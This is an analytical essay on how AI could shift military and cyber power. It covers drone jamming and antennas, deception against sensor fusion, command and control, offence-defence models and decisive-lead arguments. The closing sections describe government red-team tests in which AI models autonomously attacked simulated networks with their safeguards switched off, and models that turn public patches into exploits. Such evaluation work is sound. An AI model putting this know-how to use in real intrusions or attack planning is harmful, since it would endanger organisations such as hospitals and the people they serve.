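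The journalists credit better antennas. An antenna with several elements can block signals from the direction of a jammer, and more elements let it block more jammers. Russia moved from four elements to eight by March 2024 and twelve by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence says a sixteen-element version is now in mass production. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukraine was adapting. The measure is crude, since nobody outside the Russian military knows where the bombs were aimed, and the two areas may have had different kinds of target.

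Those improvements took Russian engineers more than two years. Even if AI could design the next antenna in weeks, Russia would still need the parts. Ukrainian intelligence has identified 37 foreign components in the antennas, 28 of them American.

### Hiding against finding

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that, within the first quarter of the new century, it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Lin (2025) recalls this prediction in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of a book by Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report. Satellites and drones have multiplied since then, and AI can sort through their images faster than any team of analysts. But Geist argues that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching.

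His argument begins with sensor fusion, which combines reports from radars, cameras, radio receivers and other sensors into one picture of what is where. A program has to work out which reports refer to the same object. Suppose three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles but cannot identify them. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first sensor's list to the second's, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three.

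A good algorithm does not have to try every possibility. For two lists, a fast method always finds the best match. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a reasonable time. An enemy can make the problem harder by adding false reports.

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) propose that armies do this systematically with "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. The army would first record how its own vehicles and headquarters look to radar, cameras and radio receivers. AI would learn to produce convincing fakes and then plan how to use them. It could send out decoys, generate false radio traffic, move real units when no satellite was overhead, and let the enemy see some of those units at misleading moments.

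Geist and Blumenthal also describe deception that makes the enemy's data meaningless instead of planting a particular false belief, so that neither analysts nor their AI can tell what they are looking at. The hider has an advantage in both cases because it can study its own forces as closely as it likes, while the finder has to learn from noisy and partly false data.

Deception can be very effective, but a moderate improvement in sensors can undo much of its benefit. Suppose an army has 20 missile launchers and 180 decoys. If the enemy cannot tell them apart, it has to fire 200 missiles to be sure of destroying all the launchers. With a sensor that classifies nine objects in ten correctly, the enemy would identify 18 launchers and mistake 18 decoys for launchers, so it could destroy 18 of the 20 launchers with 36 missiles. The army would need 1,800 decoys to raise the number of missiles needed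 back to about 200.

### Why more computing power may not help

Lin gives two reasons from Geist's book why buying more computers may not solve a hard computing problem. First, some of the data is wrong. To use it, an analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and cannot test that theory with more reports of the same doubtful quality. Second, each extra sensor adds to the calculation, and the computing required can grow faster than anyone can supply it. The target may then move before the calculation is finished, making the computed location useless.

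Lin also points out two weaknesses in the argument about computing. NP-hardness concerns the worst possible case, and real battlefields may mostly involve easier ones. Approximate answers may be good enough, since a commander who wants to hit a tank does not need the best possible reconstruction of the whole battlefield.

The argument about bad data is stronger. If a decoy and a tank produce identical sensor readings, no software can tell them apart from those readings, however intelligent it is. But a decoy that matches a tank's shape, heat, radar reflection and tracks in the mud may be expensive. AI-accelerated research could also produce sensors that measure something new, which the decoy would then have to match too.

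Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects finders to gain more than hiders. In a passage from his book *Four Battlegrounds* quoted in *Hyperwar*, he writes that AI will probably make the battlefield more transparent and more lethal, making camouflage and decoys more valuable. He and Geist both think armies should invest in deception, but they disagree about whether it would be enough.

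The war in Ukraine partly supports each view. Tanks have become rare near the front because they are easy to find, as Scharre's view suggests. According to CSIS, image-recognition software can recognize some decoys and camouflage that fool people, if engineers keep retraining it as the enemy adapts. Drone pilots, however, are much harder to find. A Russian soldier who had surrendered said, "On the battlefield I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier. Only drones."

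Deception also helped American B-2 bombers conceal when and where they would strike Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025). The Pentagon later said that some of the bombers had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy. This was an old trick used against a country whose air defences were already badly damaged, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do against a stronger country.

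Successful deception may kill civilians. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) considers a case in which a false signal convinces an enemy that troops are present where there are only civilians. The enemy fires a missile, but the army that sent the signal may have been able to foresee the result, and it is unclear how much legal responsibility that army would bear.

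### Central against local command

Command and control means the people, rules and communications through which commanders direct their forces. Burdette and colleagues expect armies to stay somewhere between having one AI at headquarters direct every unit and letting swarms of drones make all their own decisions. They argue that the main difficulty in command is getting information to the right place, and that faster thinking does not remove it.

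Units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't. Jamming may block their reports, and sending a report by radio can reveal where they are. Reports also go out of date. If a squad sees a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour and its report takes five minutes to arrive, the truck may be 2.5 kilometres away by then. Some of what soldiers know never gets reported, such as how tired they are or whether the road ahead will hold a heavy vehicle. But headquarters knows where the reserves are and what is happening elsewhere.

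A chess program has none of these problems, since it has complete information about the board. In war, AI could reduce them by summarising reports and choosing which to send over a weak connection. Communications that the enemy couldn't jam would reduce the problems more, and would probably move some decisions up to headquarters.

Ukraine has strengthened both central and local control. It increasingly requires drones and other sensors to feed a shared picture of the battlefield, which gives headquarters far more information than before. AI helps to build that picture, and CSIS reports that it has replaced 99% of the human labour in analysing sounds and text for intelligence. But Ukraine also awards units points for verified hits. Headquarters can offer more points for some targets and let each unit work out how to hit them, which is a form of mission command that works partly through incentives.

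AI could also give a junior officer information that used to be available only at headquarters. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, illustrates this with an imaginary Ukrainian officer. AI flags heat signatures in a ravine as a possible artillery site, and she requests a strike while analysts at headquarters are still working through the rest of the data. This saves time, but an officer who sees only the AI's selection may have no way to notice a mistake in it.

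Jamming can lead militaries to let weapons make decisions that a local commander would otherwise make. Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found computers powerful enough to recognise targets, but no communication parts through which an operator could control the drones. The drones appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Russia has kept using them although they have caused civilian casualties.

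Bondar infers this from the drones' parts and behaviour, so it is only probable. It would be a real change from early 2025, when CSIS found that no system in the war was truly autonomous. Even so, most drones still depend on people. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and a constant connection"), a Ukrainian news report from September 2026, says that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

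The CSIS study found that Ukrainian forces still had humans decide whether to attack. How long other armies will do so is disputed. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model without the company's restrictions, and the chief executive had warned about weapons that choose whom to kill.

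### Revolution or gradual change?

Some analysts think AI is changing war slowly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that Russia and Ukraine have been working on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. Drone swarms would need AI that can also divide up tasks and coordinate attacks, which is much harder.

Attacks that look like robotic warfare can involve very little autonomy. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that weren't destroyed returned to Ukrainian lines. Soldiers controlled all of the robots and drones remotely.

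An older essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a test for such claims. A "revolution in military affairs" is a change so deep that it makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. It needs new technology and weapons, but also new methods of fighting and new organisations to carry them out. For example, Japan and the United States both had modern aircraft carriers before the Second World War, but the US Navy was better at working out how to organise and fight with them. When CSET applied this test to AI in the American and Chinese militaries, it found progress in technology and weapons but very little in methods or organisation, and it expected gradual change over the following decade or so.

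Drones in Ukraine come much closer to passing the test. Armies have largely given up tank assaults, and Bondar describes private drone schools in Russia that teach new systems faster than state schools can. But people still fly most of those drones, and the revolution so far has come more from cheap motors, cameras and batteries than from AI.

That record is weaker evidence about a technology explosion, because the gradualists were mostly judging the AI of their own time, and mostly as a component of weapons. Much faster research could produce new technology and weapons far sooner than CSET expected. Armies would still have to develop new methods and organisations themselves, and Ukraine and Russia developed theirs while losing thousands of soldiers a month.

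## Would attackers gain, and could one state pull decisively ahead?

Faster research could make conquest easier in two ways. It could produce weapons that favour attackers even when every army has them, or it could give one army weapons that let it defeat all the others. If rivals copied each other's inventions immediately, none would pull ahead, but attacking could still become easier for all of them.

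### Crossing open ground

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, James Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders, though he calls this a guess. An army that wants territory has to leave cover and cross ground that the other side is watching, while the defenders can stay dug in. If AI helps both sides find and hit targets faster, the advancing army presents more targets. Attackers could use the same technology to pin defenders down with fire, but Fearon sees no reason why it would help with that more than it helps defenders shoot at exposed troops. He also suggests that defenders could use much more sophisticated mines.

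The political scientist Alex Weisiger agrees in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He thinks advanced AI would make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take, because approaching them would become more dangerous. The front in Ukraine, where drones have made tank assaults rare, fits this view.

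Autonomous weapons may also work less well for an attacker. *Swords and Shields* points out that stickers on a stop sign have fooled a self-driving car, and that defenders can more easily arrange their surroundings to confuse a machine.

Fearon's argument is weaker for targets that can't move or hide. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese missiles already threaten those forces. The United States could protect its own missiles by moving and hiding the launchers, but that takes time, so it would matter which side had the new targeting technology first.

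Even after a successful first strike, China's army would have to cross the Taiwan Strait. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda argue that drones can help Taiwan by increasing an invader's losses and complicating its supply, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them under pressure and change how its forces fight.

### Cheap swarms

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse lean towards the view that attackers would gain, because a drone swarm currently costs much less to build than to stop. Their argument is most convincing for attacks meant to destroy something, since a swarm can wreck a power station without holding any ground.

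An attacker can also choose where to strike. Suppose a country has 50 power stations and its enemy has 1,000 drones. The enemy can send all 1,000 drones at one station. If each interceptor stops one drone and can protect only the station where it is based, the country needs 1,000 interceptors at every station, or 50,000 in total. Interceptors that could cover several stations would greatly reduce that number.

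MacAskill and Moorhouse's source for the claim is more cautious. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that larger swarms would probably help attackers at first but might later help defenders.

### Is there one balance to measure?

CNAS analyst Paul Scharre objects that the offence-defence balance is not a well-defined concept. Ukraine, for example, uses drones both to stop advancing troops and to attack refineries deep inside Russia, so drones can't be classed as simply offensive or defensive. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* similarly argues that the effect of a technology depends mostly on strategy and politics. It adds that even a defensive technology such as missile defence can be destabilising, because a country with a good enough shield might attack if it no longer feared retaliation.

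Garfinkel and Dafoe accept part of this. They define a balance only for a particular objective, kind of conflict and set of opponents. They also show that it can change with the amount each side spends. Under an older definition, the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence. This implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat a $2 million defence, which is often wrong. For example, if a country can afford a wall along only half its border, invaders will go round it, but with twice the money the country can close the gap.

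France had this problem in 1940. Its Maginot Line of fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked where the line was missing. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

### What happens when both sides build more

Their model of an invasion generalises the example of the wall. Suppose an invader can choose among ten roads, each with room for one brigade of a few thousand soldiers. The defenders have better cover, so the invader loses two soldiers for every defender on a road it attacks. The defenders don't know which roads the invader will choose, so they spread out evenly. The invader fills as many roads as it can. The force that breaks through is

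$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\; a_i - Bd)$$

where $N$ is the number of roads, $a_i$ is the attacking force on road $i$, $d$ is the defending force on each road and $B$ is the number of attackers lost per defender. With ten roads and $B = 2$, equal armies give these results:

| Size of each army (brigades) | Defenders on each road | Roads attacked | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
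| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the defenders are spread thin and the invader can overwhelm them wherever it concentrates, so growing from one brigade to two on each side lets a larger force through. But each road has room for only one attacking brigade, and half a brigade of defenders is enough to stop it. Once the defenders can put half a brigade on every road, no attackers get through.

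Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They report that a far more detailed simulation by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also produced it. They apply it to the Normandy landings of 1944 as well. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so German troops had to guard many beaches. But the Allies were running out of room, and Sword Beach became congested. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended every likely beach more easily.

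Whether attackers gain early on depends on how one measures success. In the table, the share of the invading army that breaks through starts falling immediately, from 80% to 60% to 40%. Attackers gain at first only because a smaller share of a larger army can still be more soldiers. Garfinkel and Dafoe count soldiers because a larger force can take more ground and attack the remaining defenders from behind. Counting soldiers makes sense if the invader has a fixed objective, like capturing one city. If the invader then has to defeat reserves that have grown as fast as its own army, the share matters more, and defenders benefit from growth from the start.

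### Where the model could fail

The defenders' eventual advantage depends on the roads being crowded. If an invader could put its whole army on one road, 80% of it would break through however large the two armies became, so more soldiers would get through as the armies grew.

Missile attacks on a ship come closer to this case. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two of ten missiles get past, or 20 of 100, and a few hits may sink the ship. To stop them all, it would need to surround itself with so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers to keep helping the attacker.

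Defensive drones could do better, because they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets one after another. A large enough defensive swarm might cover the air around an aircraft carrier without gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. It matters less if guns or other weapons stop swarms better than drones do.

Costs also affect how long the attacker's advantage lasts. Suppose defending forces in the road example cost twice as much as attacking ones, and both countries spend the same amount. The force that breaks through then peaks at 2.5 brigades instead of 1.2, and the invader is not stopped completely until both sides spend twice as much as in the original example. So even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that swarms are cheap to build and expensive to stop, defenders could still gain in the end, but later and at greater cost.

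The model also assumes that the defenders cannot tell where the attack will come. If AI-assisted surveillance revealed the location early enough, they could move their forces to the right roads, but better deception would make that harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe varied their assumptions, including those about reinforcements, and found that the basic pattern held under reasonable changes.

Automated factories could take countries through both phases quickly. If output doubled every year, armies would grow fivefold in about two and a third years, enough to go from the first row of the table to the last. The attacker's advantage might then last only a few years, but a government that expected it to disappear would have a reason to attack before it did.

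The front in Ukraine looks like the later phase. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, or about nine per kilometre, which leaves few gaps. Long-range strikes look more like the early phase, because neither Ukraine nor Russia has enough air defence to protect every refinery and power station.

A large advantage for attackers may not be the worst outcome. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier, since they can deter attack cheaply. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively small. They do worst between these extremes, because they spend heavily on deterrence and any war they fight is large.

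### A lead of a few months

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides have the same technology. The best-known argument that one side could get far ahead is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that once AI can do AI research, a country a few months ahead might have AI much more capable than people while its rival's AI is still only about as capable as people. The leader could then use its AI to design weapons, run robot factories and break into the rival's computers.

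Aschenbrenner expects militaries without advanced AI to be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and calls this view the dominance doctrine. His examples include billions of drones, and factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks the leading state could destroy a rival's military power without suffering significant casualties.

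Accelerating growth would help the leader keep its advantage. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is a year ahead stays larger by the same proportion, but if growth keeps getting faster, that proportion rises. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy of size $e^{t^2}$. A country one unit of time ahead is about 20 times larger than its rival at $t = 1$ and about 150 times larger at $t = 2$, even though both follow the same path. They chose the formula to show the effect, so the figures are not forecasts.

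AI has already produced sudden advances of several decades in particular fields. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. In a regular competition, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, until the 2070s. Generous, Cook and Pruet expect the cost of such research to fall most where answers are easy to check. Their examples include codebreaking, the design of explosive charges and new ways to identify underwater vehicles.

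As of November 2025, Generous and his co-authors knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that this is not very reassuring, because a country that made such a breakthrough would keep it secret. A country would also need much more than a better design to gain a decisive lead. For example, a navy that discovered how to identify submarines more accurately would still have to build and place the sensors.

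### Why opponents may keep up

Weisiger thinks people overestimate what a more intelligent opponent could achieve, because an army can make itself unpredictable. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, the enemy's AI can predict the choice correctly only half the time until the troops start moving. Fearon makes the same point. The enemy could still use AI to learn the route once the order went out, or to prepare better for both routes.

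Some brilliant victories also depended on luck. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had realized this sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. Weisiger argues that AI might find the best available gamble, but it would still be a gamble. New military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

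On speed, Weisiger argues that each successful weapon gives the other side a reason to find a counter. Both armies in Ukraine have responded to drones with targeted jamming and netting. The weapons that give one side its advantage also become the enemy's main targets, so the side with better AI would have to keep replacing them, and its production capacity would limit what it could do. He expects larger gains against outdated armies than against a modern opponent that lacks only AGI.

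The strategist Colin Gray gave similar reasons in 1996 for doubting that the American lead in precision weapons would last. Wirtz (2025) reviews them in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* and thinks Gray was largely right. Gray expected opponents to adapt, since in war "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday." He also expected the technology to spread especially quickly, because so much of it came from civilian companies, and warned that an army that relied on information would suffer more when an enemy cut off that information.

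Inventing a technology first may also matter less than using it well. Scharre said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are competing mainly over adoption. He noted that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget.

Much of this evidence comes from opponents with similar technology. Russia and Ukraine can usually counter each other's drones because they buy many of the same parts and understand how the drones work. Weisiger also mostly treats AGI as a better and faster commander, while Aschenbrenner writes about AI that invents and builds weapons. If robots could expand production, the need to replace lost weapons would be much less of a limit. Weisiger is therefore convincing about what AI could do with today's weapons, but less so about a rival with the weapons of 2060.

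### What happened in the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. *AGI as National Security*, a summary of his argument, puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and says this lead brought total dominance even though the two sides had similar numbers.

Several technologies helped the coalition defeat Iraq in 1991. According to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, bombing had been inaccurate for most of the previous fifty years. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than the Allies had dropped on Germany, but air power wasn't decisive. By 1991 the United States had many more laser-guided weapons. Wirtz explains that precision strikes disabled Iraq's command and control, while satellite navigation let American tanks cross a desert without landmarks and surprise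 the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. After more than five weeks of bombing, the ground war lasted about 100 hours. The coalition lost a few hundred soldiers.

But technology explains only part of this. Stephen Biddle later argued that Iraqi mistakes made American technology much more effective. Iraqi troops piled sand around their vehicles, which revealed their positions but did little to stop modern tank shells, and they often failed to post lookouts. Some US Marines fought in 1960s tanks without the newest sights and armour, and they also lost very few. If the technological lead had been the whole explanation, those Marines should have done much worse.

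The terrain also suited the coalition. The side that can see and shoot farther benefits fully in open desert, but it loses much of that advantage in a city or forest, where the two sides often first see each other at close range.

The coalition also had nearly six months to bring its forces to Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did little to interfere. The war therefore shows that a lead of two or three decades can be decisive against an isolated army that fights badly in open country. It is much weaker evidence about a fight between the United States and China.

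Later events give some support to both sides. Iraq had still not caught up when the United States invaded in 2003, and it lost quickly again. However, the United States could not impose the government it wanted there, and Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not the reason. China did adapt, and by 2025 Fearon considered its missiles a serious threat to American forces in the western Pacific. A rival with enough money and time could evidently offset the advantage that had defeated Iraq.

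### Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh

In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan took six weeks to recapture much of the territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Fearon credits Azerbaijan's early use of drones with helping its attack succeed, but also credits drones with helping Ukraine's defenders hold back Russia.

Azerbaijan bought its drones from Turkey and Israel. Armenian forces relied mostly on Soviet-era air defences, which were poorly suited to small, slow aircraft. Azerbaijan also flew old An-2 biplanes over the front by remote control. When Armenian crews switched on their radars or fired at the biplanes, they revealed their positions and drones could attack them. Azerbaijan benefited from these tactics as well as from good drones.

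Azerbaijan's drones couldn't win the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war alone. Azerbaijan advanced fastest in the flatter south, where vehicles had less cover. To take Shusha, a town on a mountain ridge, its infantry climbed through forests and fought at close range in weather that often kept drones away. Armenia agreed to a ceasefire within days of losing the town. Azerbaijan had about three times Armenia's population and had spent much more on its forces, but still lost nearly 3,000 soldiers.

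The war in Nagorno-Karabakh suggests that measuring a technological lead in years can be misleading. Azerbaijan had not invented anything that Armenia could not have bought, but Armenia lacked an adequate defence when the war began and could not build one in six weeks. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, have had years to adapt to each other's drones. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* similarly argues that a temporary advantage can be enough for conquest, even if neither attack nor defence gains over the centuries.

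### How large a lead, and for how long?

Aschenbrenner's claim about months and his Gulf War comparison are consistent only if technology advances very quickly. If a lead of 20 to 30 years is decisive, the time needed to build it up depends on the speed of progress:

| Speed of military research | Head start worth 20–30 years |
|---|---|
| Today's speed | 20–30 years |
| 10 times faster | 2–3 years |
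| 30 times faster | 8–12 months |
| 100 times faster | About 2–4 months |

The second row corresponds to a century of progress in a decade, and the third to MacAskill and Moorhouse's model without physical bottlenecks, which gives more than three hundred years in a decade. Weapons research would have to go at least that fast for a lead of "mere months" to match the one in the Gulf War. AI research might go that fast, but weapons also need trials and factories. Aschenbrenner's argument is more believable with a lead of two or three years.

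The lead also has to last long enough to use. The Gulf War took almost seven months from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait to the ceasefire, even though most of the weapons already existed. If both countries were equally slow to produce new weapons, the leader would keep its lead, but the follower would have more time to notice what was coming and find a cheap counter. If the leader needs three years to field a new missile and its rival can build convincing decoys in one, the leader may never get to use its advantage.

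Winning with few casualties also takes a much greater advantage than winning narrowly. Under the Lanchester square law, a force needs about 50 times the enemy's fighting strength to win while losing only 1% of its units. Burdette and colleagues expect a quality advantage of at most nine to one over a capable opponent, so the leader would also need about 2.4 times as many units. If its output doubled every year, a production head start of about 15 months would be enough. At the slower growth that Binder expects in the first few years, the leader would need a much longer head start.

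Weisiger's argument only requires that rivals develop counters good enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, and that they do so before the leader can win. Their technology can still be behind the leader's. In Ukraine, armies have put up nets within weeks, but Russia needed more than two years to develop its best anti-jamming antennas. If research sped up tenfold on only one side, that side would make another twenty years of progress at today's pace during a two-year delay. Weisiger is right about great powers if their AI stays within about a year of each other's and research speeds up about tenfold, because the technology gap would then be closer to ten years than to thirty. An AI lead of several years would be much more dangerous, although a rival with nuclear weapons might still be too risky to invade.

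## Would AI help cyber attackers more than defenders?

New missiles take time to test and build, but a cyber attack is mostly software, so an attacker can use a better method within days of discovering it. Some defences spread just as quickly, since a software company can send a fix to millions of customers overnight. Others spread more slowly because they depend on overworked staff at a hospital or water company.

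### The race to repair a flaw

Many cyber attacks depend on a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers did not intend, such as reading private files. Others start with a stolen password or a deceived employee. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a reliable way of turning the flaw into access or damage. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a repair and install it on every computer that runs the program.

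An organisation is exposed from the day attackers have an exploit for a flaw in its software until the day it installs the patch. Publishing a patch can start a race between attackers building an exploit and organisations installing it, because the patch gives attackers a clue to where the flaw is. In the invented example below, a software company publishes a patch on day 0.

| | Attackers have an exploit | Hospital installs the repair | Days exposed |
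|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 30 | Day 20 | 0 |
| Both sides ten times faster | Day 3 | Day 2 | 0 |
| Only attackers faster, by 30 times | Day 1 | Day 20 | 19 |
| Attackers 30 times faster, hospital four times | Day 1 | Day 5 | 4 |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the hospital stays safe. But the hospital's delay in installing repairs may be hard to shorten. AI could write a repair in minutes, but someone at the hospital would still have to check that it doesn't break the patient records system and find a time to restart the computers.

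Even a hospital that installed every update immediately would sometimes be vulnerable. The code of the web browser Firefox is public, and repairs can appear there before users receive them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers found in October 2026 that the AI model GLM 5.3 could turn such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Users could not have installed the repairs in time, so only Firefox's developers could shorten the delay.

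### A test on a well-protected network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for AI to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. AISI reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 steps per attempt.

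AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

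| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No person helped the models during the attack. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

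Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test was easier than a real attack in three ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

For war, the absence of defenders is probably the most important difference. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, and a team that noticed the intrusion in that time could have disconnected the affected computers. But a small organisation may have nobody monitoring its computers on a Sunday night. The safeguards matter less, because a government with its own model could leave them out. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge, because the models might have gained the same access without it, but more slowly.

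All 23 successes were also against one network. The testing company Irregular ran a separate evaluation using real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite". So some targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra, even though it could take over a fairly well-protected company network.

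### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use.

Some critics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

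The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But companies had also started spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had paid to run the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

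This division is awkward for defenders, because the model improved most clearly at the part of the work that attackers need more. But defenders benefit too, because they can use a model that builds exploits to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves engineers from investigating false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that AI models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

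### How long does a head start last?

Early access to an AI model helps defenders most if attackers will later use the same model. Attackers would then find many of the flaws that defenders had already found and could have fixed. This head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model.

Attackers will probably get a capable model from the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot monitor or cut off someone running such a model privately, and users can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, but cautioned that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the closed models' most recent jumps.

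A large software company can search its code and write fixes in six months, but some of its customers may take much longer to install them. If a factory updates its machines once a year, attackers could have a comparable model for months before the next update.

More than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in an open letter in August 2026. They said that organisations had only months to prepare and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's more hopeful argument that using the "defenders' window" decisively could make computer systems much more secure. Many of the signatories sell AI or security services and would profit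 from that effort, but British government officials have given similar advice.

### Who installs the repairs?

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks attackers can currently use AI much more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attacker learns immediately whether an exploit works, and AI is good at tasks with such clear results. A defender often gets no clear sign of success and has to change systems while people are using them. A bad repair can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

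This applies better to the organisations that run software than to the companies that write it. Before releasing a repair, a software company can try it on thousands of copies of its program and use automated tests to check that the program still works. Software companies have sped up their repairs a great deal. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received repairs for more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 alone, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

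When software companies fix flaws faster, the organisations that use their software have more fixes to install. If a hospital with two technicians used to receive ten important fixes a month and now receives fifty, it may fall further behind even though each product is getting safer. Organisations with little money are already behind. The NCSC press release *Cyber chief* warns that British organisations' habit of buying "tech on the cheap" has exposed old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit.

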